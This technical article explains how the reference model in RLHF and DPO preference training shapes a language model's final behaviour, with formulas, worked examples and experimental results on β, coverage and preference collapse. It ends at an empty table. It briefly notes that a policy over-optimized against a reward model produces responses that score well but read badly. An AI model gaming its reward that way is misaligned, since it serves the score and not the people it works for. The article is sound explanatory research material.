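# How Much the Reference Model Determines Aligned Behavior: The Empirical Evidence

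## Base models, reference models and preference training

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, which estimate how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a passage and write responses one token at a time. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the base model behave as an assistant. Much of it is preference training, in which people or other AI models compare responses and training makes the better ones more probable. This training usually penalizes straying too far from a frozen earlier model, called the reference model.

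Researchers disagree about how much of a finished assistant's behavior comes from the model that preference training starts with and how much comes from the preference training itself. The answer affects whether developers who care about an assistant's values should focus on the pretraining text or the preference comparisons.

### One prompt, three models

In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. This is a reasonable continuation, since plenty of text on the web runs that way. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, names Bush in one sentence, gives the dates of his two terms in another, and then stops. Both models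 had the fact, but post-training made the model treat the prompt as a question.

A third model, called the SFT checkpoint, comes between these two. Developers produce it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. The SFT checkpoint would already answer the 2006 prompt and stop, and its answer might be hard to tell from Tülu's.

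The effect of preference training is easier to see when several answers have the right form but differ in quality. Lambert's example is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Another mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A base model might continue the request with more exercise questions. An SFT checkpoint could plausibly produce either answer. After preference training, the model should give the Rayleigh answer more often and the vague one less often. A single item of preference data consists of a prompt and two responses, with the better response marked.

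The standard way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that later work copied, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, using a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single score. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeler would pick one response over the other, so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means labelers would pick the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Finally, the SFT checkpoint wrote responses to new prompts, the reward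 model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the checkpoint's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so prompting the base model well could produce some of the improvement. The preference data was also noisy, as labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

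### Reward minus a penalty for moving

RLHF looks for the model, or "policy" in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the dataset *D*, *y* is a response, π is the model in training and *r* is the reward model's score. The left-hand term is the average score of the model's own responses, and the right-hand term is the KL penalty. π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, also called the reference policy, whose weights stay fixed. KL divergence measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. It is calculated by dividing the probability that the model in training gives one of its own responses by the probability that the reference model gives the same response, taking the logarithm,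 and averaging over many responses.

Narrowing the reference model's range of responses increases the divergence much less than making a response it almost never gives common. If the trained model drops half of what the reference model would produce and keeps the rest in the same proportions, every remaining response becomes twice as probable and the divergence is log 2, about 0.7. If the trained model instead spends half of its samples on a response that the reference model would give once in a million, the divergence is about 6.2.

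The coefficient β converts divergence into units of reward. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the penalty is 0.07 for the narrowing and 0.62 for the foreign response, so the foreign response improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.62. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, and a smaller one increases the reward model's influence.

Developers want the penalty because a reward model represents human judgment imperfectly, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce responses that score well but read badly. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty for this reason. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) adds that it preserves variety, because without it the theoretically optimal policy always gives the single highest-scoring response to a prompt. The objective also has an exact solution, which reweights the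 reference model's probabilities.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and uses that solution to do without a separate reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves. Let *m*(*y*) be the movement of a response *y*: the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

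$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred response, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, and σ the function that turns log odds into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference model, compared with the rejected one. It counts movement from the reference model and takes no account of where the two responses end up.

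Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on an SFT checkpoint of Mistral 7B, with that checkpoint as the reference model and β at 0.1. DPO counts a pair as correctly ranked if training raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The trained model met that standard on 72% of held-out pairs, but it gave the better response the higher probability in just under 50%, up from 43.5% before training. In many pairs, the SFT checkpoint had favored the worse response, and DPO narrowed the gap without reversing it.

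### Four ways the starting model enters

In InstructGPT's pipeline, supervised models supplied the policy's initial weights, the reference for the KL penalty, most of the responses that labelers compared, and the starting point for the reward model. Different models can fill these roles, and the starting model influences the final model differently through each one.

Preference training makes many small adjustments to existing weights, so behavior the preference data doesn't cover may well stay the same. The initial weights have this influence even without a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi list two methods, SimPO and ORPO, that use no reference model, but a model trained with either still starts from pretrained weights.

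The reference model in the penalty term is normally a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint from which preference training starts, but it can be a different model. Liu and colleagues also ran DPO with stronger models as the reference, so the penalty discouraged divergence from a different model than the one being trained.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces when sampled. Theorists call how readily a model produces the best responses its coverage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the importance of coverage with a toy task in which the model was rewarded for producing one particular film quotation, with no partial credit. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% probability of producing the quotation, showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started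 at about 0.5%, never learned it. The two models also differ in size and generation, so these figures do not establish a general threshold. Cleaner evidence comes from models fine-tuned toward or away from the quotation before reinforcement learning. Models with the raised probability learned it quickly, and models with the lowered probability failed completely.

However, the limit depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues found that when near misses earned partial credit, training could instill behavior that the starting model almost never showed. Reward models also give graded scores, so poor coverage may be less of a constraint in preference training than in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong.

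In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that identical post-training produces different results on different base models because of what each model can already do. In Qu's synthetic tasks, small models that reliably performed every component skill could still fail to improve if sampling never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions fixed this. Qu therefore treats midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, as preparation for post-training.

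DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, which any model may have written. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base scored markedly higher on an instruction-following benchmark after training on pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than after training on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through post-training, did better with their own pairs. The best source of responses therefore depended on the starting model, even when the training method was the same.

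Developers also build reward models from language models, and a reward model keeps some of the original model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom". This influence can reach the assistant even when the KL penalty is weak, because it is part of the reward.

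Strictly, "reference model" means only the anchor. In practice the term is used more loosely, partly because one SFT checkpoint often fills several roles. Christian and colleagues write "base" in the formula where most authors write "ref", and Lambert's slides at one point describe the penalty as keeping the policy close to the base model. But the two differ substantially. An SFT checkpoint has already learned to behave as an assistant, so a model that stays close to it may behave very differently from the base model. Current recipes widen the gap because they have more stages than InstructGPT's three, and the reference model in a late stage may already have been through preference training.

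### Three meanings of "how much"

Asking how much the starting model determines can mean asking what changes when someone swaps it and holds everything else fixed, what share of the differences among existing models it accounts for, or how much of its influence survives further training. Christian and colleagues report evidence on all three, so their work is a convenient place to see how they differ.

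Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings, then ranked single words by the score each reward model gave them. The Llama-based model ranked words of agency, such as those for success and ability, higher than the Gemma-based model did, and ranked words of communion, such as those for love and friendship, lower. This is good evidence that the choice of starting model caused the difference, but the two starting models differed in their makers' post-training as well as their pretraining. Christian and colleagues separately checked the purely pretrained versions and found the same split in the probabilities those models gave to the words, which points to pretraining as the origin.

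An earlier study by members of the same group estimated the base model's share. Across ten leading reward models, the choice between Llama and Gemma accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words. This percentage depends on which models were compared as well as on how strongly the base model affects the rankings. If all ten had been built on Llama, the base model would have explained none of the variance, however strong its effect. The remaining 73% can't all be attributed to the preference data, because it also includes the effects of model size, training settings and chance.

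Christian and colleagues tested whether the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models survives preference training by saving the models every 1,000 steps as they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and held steady from about a third of the way through. In runs on a larger dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

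A study can answer one of these questions without answering the others. Comparing two base models is enough to show that swapping them matters, but not to estimate how much of the variation across the industry the base model explains. Following one model through training can show what persists, but not what the same training would have done to a different base model. Sometimes no single share exists. In *InCo-DPO*, the set of preference pairs that worked better for one starting model worked worse for others, so the effect of the data depends on the model, and a percentage credited to either one alone would change with the choice of the other.

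## What the theory says a reference model should do

RLHF and DPO share an objective with an exact solution, so it is possible to calculate how much a reference model should count before looking at any experiment. For a given prompt, the policy that does best on the objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

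*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log Z. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference model's terms cancel and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change log Z. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The only maximum is therefore at π\*.

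Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. For any two responses A and B to the same prompt, however, it drops out:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

The reference model supplies the starting log odds, the preference data supply a shift, and β sets the size of the shift.

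### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. When the reference model gives one of the two, it gives A 20% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives A at the optimum, both in this case and when the reference odds for A are one in a million.

| β | Reference gives A 20% | Reference odds for A are one in a million |
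|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

At β = 1, the reference model's preference for B outweighs the raters' preference for A, so the trained model still gives B more often. At β = 0.1, the raters' preference shifts the log odds by 10 instead of 1, which is enough to make A more likely. If the reference model favored B by a million to one, though, the trained model would still give A only about 2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 would raise that to almost 100%.

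The reference model's influence can thus go from nearly total to negligible over a small range of settings. At β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the aligned model favors the response raters prefer unless the reference model makes the other response more than about 22,000 times as likely.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model gives successful responses zero probability, the optimal policy does too, because any other policy would incur an infinite penalty. Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the million-to-one case is more realistic.

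### How DPO's loss follows

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the formula backwards. If every reward function has an optimal policy, then a policy also implies a reward function, namely the one for which it would be optimal. Solving for that reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,m(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where *m*(*y*) is again the movement of a response away from the reference model. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards, and the probability that raters prefer *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>* is σ(β[*m*(*y<sub>w</sub>*) − *m*(*y<sub>l</sub>*)]). The negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss.

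DPO is therefore reward modeling in which a response's score is β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that any reward function can be written in this form by adding a suitable constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

The derivation also explains why DPO can leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. In the worked example at β = 1, the loss is lowest when A has risen from 20% to 40%, which still leaves B more likely. Liu and colleagues found that DPO often narrowed the gap between two responses without reversing it. This is compatible with the derivation, although stopping training too soon could produce the same pattern.

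The theory takes the reference model as given, but DPO works best when that model generated the responses in the preference data. When the SFT checkpoint that generated them wasn't available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference.

### The reference model as a prior

The two-response formula has the form of Bayes' rule, in which the log odds after seeing evidence equal the log odds before plus the weight of the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the optimization as actual Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponential of reward over β as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. On this reading, the penalty is more than a safeguard added to reward maximization, because without it there would be no prior to update.

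The comparison with Bayesian updating fits less well in one respect, because the developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β, whereas in ordinary updating the data determine it. At β = 1, the raters' odds of 2.7 to one multiply the prior odds once. At β = 0.1, they multiply them ten times, as though ten independent comparisons had all come out the same way. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. It also doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

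The more useful part of their argument may be the distinction between specifying a target distribution and getting a model to approximate it. Developers have to do both, and training can converge perfectly on a bad target or miss a good one.

### A biased target

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that the RLHF target is wrong for the large class of prompts that have no single correct answer. For these prompts, they want a model to give each response as often as raters favor it, a property they call preference matching. Formally, the probability of a response should be e<sup>r</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>r</sup> over all responses, where r is a response's reward. For example, a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to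 80.

The standard objective misses this target even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. In the worked example at β = 1, raters prefer A 73% of the time, but the trained model gives A 40% of the time, only because the reference model started at 20%. If the reference model had started at 50%, the trained model would have matched the raters' 73%.

Tuning β doesn't solve the problem. A β of about 0.42 gives 73% for this pair, but a pair with different reference odds needs a different value. If the reference model already favors A more than the raters do, no value works, because the shift can only push further toward A. Removing the penalty is worse, as Xiao and colleagues point out, because even a 51% majority would then get its preferred response every time.

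Measuring the distance from the reference model differently doesn't help either. KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, all of which penalize some function of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. For a given prompt, the reward determines that ratio, and the final probability is the ratio times the reference model's probability. Xiao and colleagues add that divergences other than KL fail to reproduce the raters' split even when the reference model gives the responses equal probability and β is 1.

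The choice of divergence can still change the numbers a lot. A forward KL penalty averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, under this penalty, the lower-reward alternatives can keep a share of at most β times their share under the reference model, divided by the reward gap. In the worked example at β = 0.1, B keeps at most 8%. Solving the same objective for the million-to-one case gives A about 90%, compared with 2% under the standard penalty. The reference model holds A back much less under forward KL, but the result still doesn't match the raters' 73%.

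The bias is most extreme when the reference model gives nearly all the probability to one of two responses. The aligned model then does the same, and the minority preference disappears, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. To see how often this might happen, they sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the responses' probabilities. The reference models' relative preferences clustered near 0% and 100%, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly.

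Length probably explains much of the clustering, since the probability of an exact text shrinks with every token. A model may give one particular 200-word defense of vegan food a tiny probability and still defend vegan food often. The measurements therefore show collapse between specific texts, but not how much of it carries over to the views those texts express.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y|x) for each response. Averaged over responses, the bonus equals the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. They derive the bonus by requiring that it depend only on a response's own probability and that it make preference matching optimal. These requirements lead to a differential equation whose only solutions are −log π plus terms that don't affect training. The new objective is the standard one with β = 1 and a reference model that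 assigns all responses equal probability.

However, nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reference model that treats all strings alike does nothing to discourage them. With the pure version, OPT-1.3B's perplexity was above 2,300, against about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back in a smaller role. Responses that are reasonably probable under that model get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the usual KL penalty.

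This conditional version brought the language model's preferences over pairs of responses closer to the reward model's. Xiao and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's responses also more than doubled in average length, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Because the reward model also supplied the training signal, the divergence measures how well the optimization worked, not whether people would see their own views better represented.

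*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to maximizing average reward. A KL penalty can counteract this pressure but not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. A KL penalty then only has to keep the model near its starting point.

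### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

A good target is of little use if the starting model's coverage is too poor for training to reach it. The simplest example of the role of coverage is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model, scores them and returns the best, without changing any weights.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as

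$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\,|\,x)}\right]$$

where 𝒴\*<sub>x</sub> is the set of highest-reward responses to prompt *x*. For one prompt, the fraction is the number of samples one should expect to draw before seeing a best response, so smaller values mean better coverage. Averaging this cost gives hard prompts a heavy weight. If a model finds a best response half the time on half its prompts and once in a thousand tries on the others, its average success rate is about 25%, but its coverage is a poor 501.

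If the best response has probability *p*, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. When *p* is 20%, ten samples miss it 11% of the time, but when *p* is one in a million, even ten thousand samples miss it 99% of the time. Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is at most the coverage divided by N, so a developer can use coverage to estimate how many samples to draw.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure of coverage. For a target policy that does a task well, they consider the fraction of its responses that the model under study is at least N times less likely to produce than the target is. They prove that best-of-N with on the order of N samples falls short of the target by about this fraction. Good coverage, meaning a small fraction, is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

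Base models are usually judged by cross-entropy, the average loss at predicting text, but Chen and colleagues show that this can be misleading. For example, if a coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses on average, a model fitted to a hundred tosses will probably have no heads in its data and will give heads a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the truth is then infinite, even though the outcomes it fails to cover make up only 0.1% of tosses. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage predicted success better.

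Two base models with similar losses may therefore be quite different starting points for post-training. The distribution behind real text is unknown, so Chen and colleagues use proxies for coverage. They prove their result only for best-of-N and describe the need for coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood. Studies of reasoning models have since tried to measure that need.

### How training can lose coverage

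Best-of-N always samples from the starting model. Reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained, whose coverage changes as it learns. Huang and colleagues prove that this coverage can get drastically worse even as the average reward rises at every step.

The example has a single prompt. The base model gives the best response, with a reward of 1, a probability of 1/6. It gives a slightly inferior response a probability of 1/3, and many worthless responses share the remaining half. Training uses REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, two widely used post-training methods. Each step promotes a response according to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The inferior response starts out twice as probable as the best one, so it gains faster. It takes probability from the worthless responses, and eventually much of the best response's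 share as well. By the time it dominates, the best response's reward barely exceeds the average and its probability is tiny, so training almost stops promoting it.

A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this. For the final policy to strongly prefer the best response, β has to be small enough that a slight reward difference can overcome the base model's two-to-one preference. A penalty that weak barely pulls the policy back until the best response has become extremely rare.

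In the worst case, before the policy can get within 0.0001 of the maximum reward and stay there, it must pass through a stage at which the best response has a probability below one in ten billion, even though sampling from the base model would have found that response in six draws on average. But the two leading responses in that case differ in reward by only 0.0003, so a model stuck on the worse one loses almost no reward. The result may matter more for behavior than for reward, because two responses with nearly equal scores can differ in ways that the reward model doesn't measure, and the one the starting model favored can remain the most likely for most of a training run.

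A less extreme version better shows how long training can take in practice. Huang and colleagues set the two rewards at 1 and 0.8 and the base model's probability of giving the best response at 1/16. With a fixed reference model, training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

Their solution is to replace the reference model periodically with the current policy. Resetting it every 100 steps cut the time to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520. Resets allow a much stronger penalty, because each round needs to achieve only a small improvement on the one before. If every round reaches its optimum, the result after *t* rounds is

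$$\pi_t(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\;e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would give with β divided by *t*. In the first worked example, rounds at β = 1 would take A from 20% to 40%, then 65%, then 83%, and after ten rounds to the 99.98% that β = 0.1 gives in one. The destination is the same, but in this idealized version the best response never loses probability along the way. When each round is solved only approximately, but accurately enough, Huang and colleagues prove that for most prompts the policy gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did.

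With a fixed reference model, β limits how far the preference data can shift the odds. Resets remove that overall limit because the shift grows every round, so enough rounds can overcome any nonzero starting odds set by the original reference model.

The guarantees on training time depend on two simplifications. Huang and colleagues model post-training as adjusting weights on top of fixed features, and they treat each response as a single choice. Real models also adjust their features, and they write token by token. Huang and colleagues expect the main ideas to carry over, but they haven't proved it.

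### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't include the weights that training starts from. Two models trained against the same reference model and reward should therefore end up identical if both reach the optimum. Developers usually stop well before that, so the result also depends on the starting weights and the path training took. DPO is especially sensitive to both because, as Raheja and Pochhi note, its KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training.

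Xiao and colleagues accept that deliberately stopping training early reduces the bias they describe to some extent, though it leaves the target as biased as before. In the worked example, stopping early would help only when β is small. A run at β = 0.1 might pass through the raters' 73% on its way to 99.98%, but a run at β = 1 that stops early leaves A between 20% and 40%, further from the raters' 73% than the optimum is.

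The formula also assumes a known reward for every response, but real preference data are finite. Many pairs have only one label, which makes the raters look unanimous. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the odds of the preferred response over the other rise, so in principle training can raise those odds without limit, regardless of the reference model and β. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant called IPO that instead aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to another proposal that replaces the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence and has a proof of robustness to over-optimization, which standard DPO lacks.

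Responses missing from the data also cause problems. According to Raheja and Pochhi, methods that learn from a fixed dataset need it to cover the responses of any policy that training might consider, while methods that generate their own responses need coverage only of the best policy's responses. DPO's implied rewards are also unreliable for responses the reference model is very unlikely to produce, because computing them involves dividing by a tiny probability.

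Some developers omit the penalty. Huang and colleagues list DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and OLMo 3 as examples, all of them recipes for training reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL instead reset the reference model periodically. Without a penalty, the reference model is no longer part of the training objective, but the starting model's weights and coverage still matter, and Huang and colleagues' proof of coverage collapse still applies.

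## Experiments that change the reference policy or the starting checkpoint

In theory, β sets how far the preference data can override the reference model. Liu and colleagues were the first to test this systematically for DPO. They varied β, trained without a reference model, and tried stronger reference models.

The experiments started from two SFT checkpoints, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2 7B, built on Meta's Llama 2 7B. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different language models, scored by GPT-4. The top-scoring response counted as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. The trained models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for GPT-4's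 bias toward long answers.

### How strong the penalty should be

The table shows each model's AlpacaEval 2 score, and how often it gave the better response in a held-out pair the higher probability.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: better response more probable | Tulu: score | Tulu: better response more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
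| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Earlier projects had trained both checkpoints at β = 0.1, which held them too close to where they started. But there is little room to set β too low. Halving it from its best value lowered the Mistral model's score by almost four points, and at 0.005 the Tulu model stopped producing usable text. Training on the same preference pairs improved Mistral by almost nine points and Tulu by two. The checkpoints differ in both base model and SFT data, so either could explain the gap.

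Liu and colleagues traced the instability to individual tokens. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it doesn't stop training from drastically changing the probabilities of a few tokens. With a small β, a small group of tokens became far less probable than under the reference model. The probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, and responses grew longer.

### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

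At β = 0.1, the Mistral model still favored the worse response in about half of the pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same problem even on training data in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with a dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, and tracked the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. When the Pythia model's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of those rankings. It had mostly strengthened the preference for the better response in pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

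This happens because DPO's loss depends on how far training has moved the log odds from the reference model's. If the reference model favors the rejected response by log odds of *c*, the ranking reverses only once training has moved the log odds by *c* toward the preferred response. The pair's loss is then −log σ(β*c*). Every pair starts at a loss of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, a pair with *c* = 1 reverses when its loss reaches 0.64, which takes very little training. The loss must fall to 0.31 for a pair with *c* = 10 and to 0.007 for one with *c* = 50.

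Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so in a response of 200 tokens, a gap of 50 takes an average disadvantage of only 22% per token. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn had much longer responses. By the time the ranking of such a pair is about to reverse, the pair's effect on the weights is around 1% of what it was at the start. At β = 0.005, the same pair would reverse at a loss of 0.58, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that correct rankings rose steadily as they lowered β.

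The previous section left open whether DPO fails to reverse rankings because its optimum favors the reference model's choice or because training stops too soon. Evidence from Chen and colleagues points to the second explanation. For four released chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a DPO-trained version of Zephyr 7B, they calculated how often a perfectly optimized model would rank pairs correctly. Their median estimates over a range of β values were 93% to 99%, while the real models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. The estimates are probably too high, because they treat unanimous raters as almost certain to be right about the wider population. Length also lowers the real models' accuracy, because raters tend to prefer long responses, which have low probabilities. But even after an adjustment for length, the real models reached only 53% or 54%, barely better than chance. So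 in practice, training preserves the reference model's rankings much more often than the objective requires.

DPO may still have worked, because a model can learn to write better responses without favoring the particular text in its training data. The Mistral model ranked pairs most accurately at β = 0.005 but scored lower there than at β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they varied the reference model's influence on DPO's loss from zero to twice the usual amount. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights stayed near their starting values. As the weights moved farther away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell.

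### Borrowing a stronger reference model

Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models as the reference in place of the starting checkpoint. Using Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on its own, raised the Mistral checkpoint's best score from 16.25 with itself as the reference to 20.25. But it lowered Tulu's best score from 10.46 to 7.85, below its score before DPO. Llama 3 70B Instruct is much stronger, at 34.40, but using it raised Tulu's best score only to 11.17 and slightly lowered the Mistral checkpoint's, to 15.37.

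Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model may need to resemble the model being trained. Mistral Instruct and the Mistral checkpoint share a base model, and Tulu descends from Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. The Mistral evidence is fairly convincing, since the Instruct reference beat the usual arrangement at four of the five β values they tried. The Tulu evidence is a gain of 0.7 points, which could easily be noise, since other AlpacaEval 2 results at around this level have standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points. The resemblance is also weaker for Tulu, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 divide text into different tokens.

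Similarity to the model being trained can't fully explain how much a reference helps either. Liu and colleagues retrained the original Mistral checkpoint with its own DPO-trained version as the reference, which could hardly have been more similar. The retrained model scored 16.75, only slightly above the reference's 16.24.

With Mistral Instruct as the reference, the best β was 1, a hundred times larger than before. This is consistent with DPO's loss, which changes the model until it favors the preferred response in each pair by somewhat more than the reference does. When the reference is a copy of the starting checkpoint, a large β means the model hardly has to change. A different reference changes the margin required for every pair, and the model has to change to reach it. Even at β = 10, where the preference data add almost nothing to that margin, the Mistral checkpoint scored 18.74, so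 much of what it learned came from the reference model.

### Removing the reference model

Simply deleting the reference model from DPO's loss makes the results worse. Liu and colleagues show that this deletion is equivalent to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus, much like the pure version of Xiao and colleagues' objective. Without the reference model, the Mistral checkpoint scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 when the model was kept and β was well chosen, and its responses were twice as long.

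Methods designed to work without a reference model replace it with something else. ORPO combines ordinary supervised training on the preferred response with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) rates each response by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred one to lead by a set margin. Without the averaging, the score of a SimPO-trained Mistral model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

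Meng and colleagues compared these methods on starting checkpoints they had made by running SFT on an open dataset, and on the developers' Instruct models, which had already been through much more extensive post-training. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Starting checkpoint | Before | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
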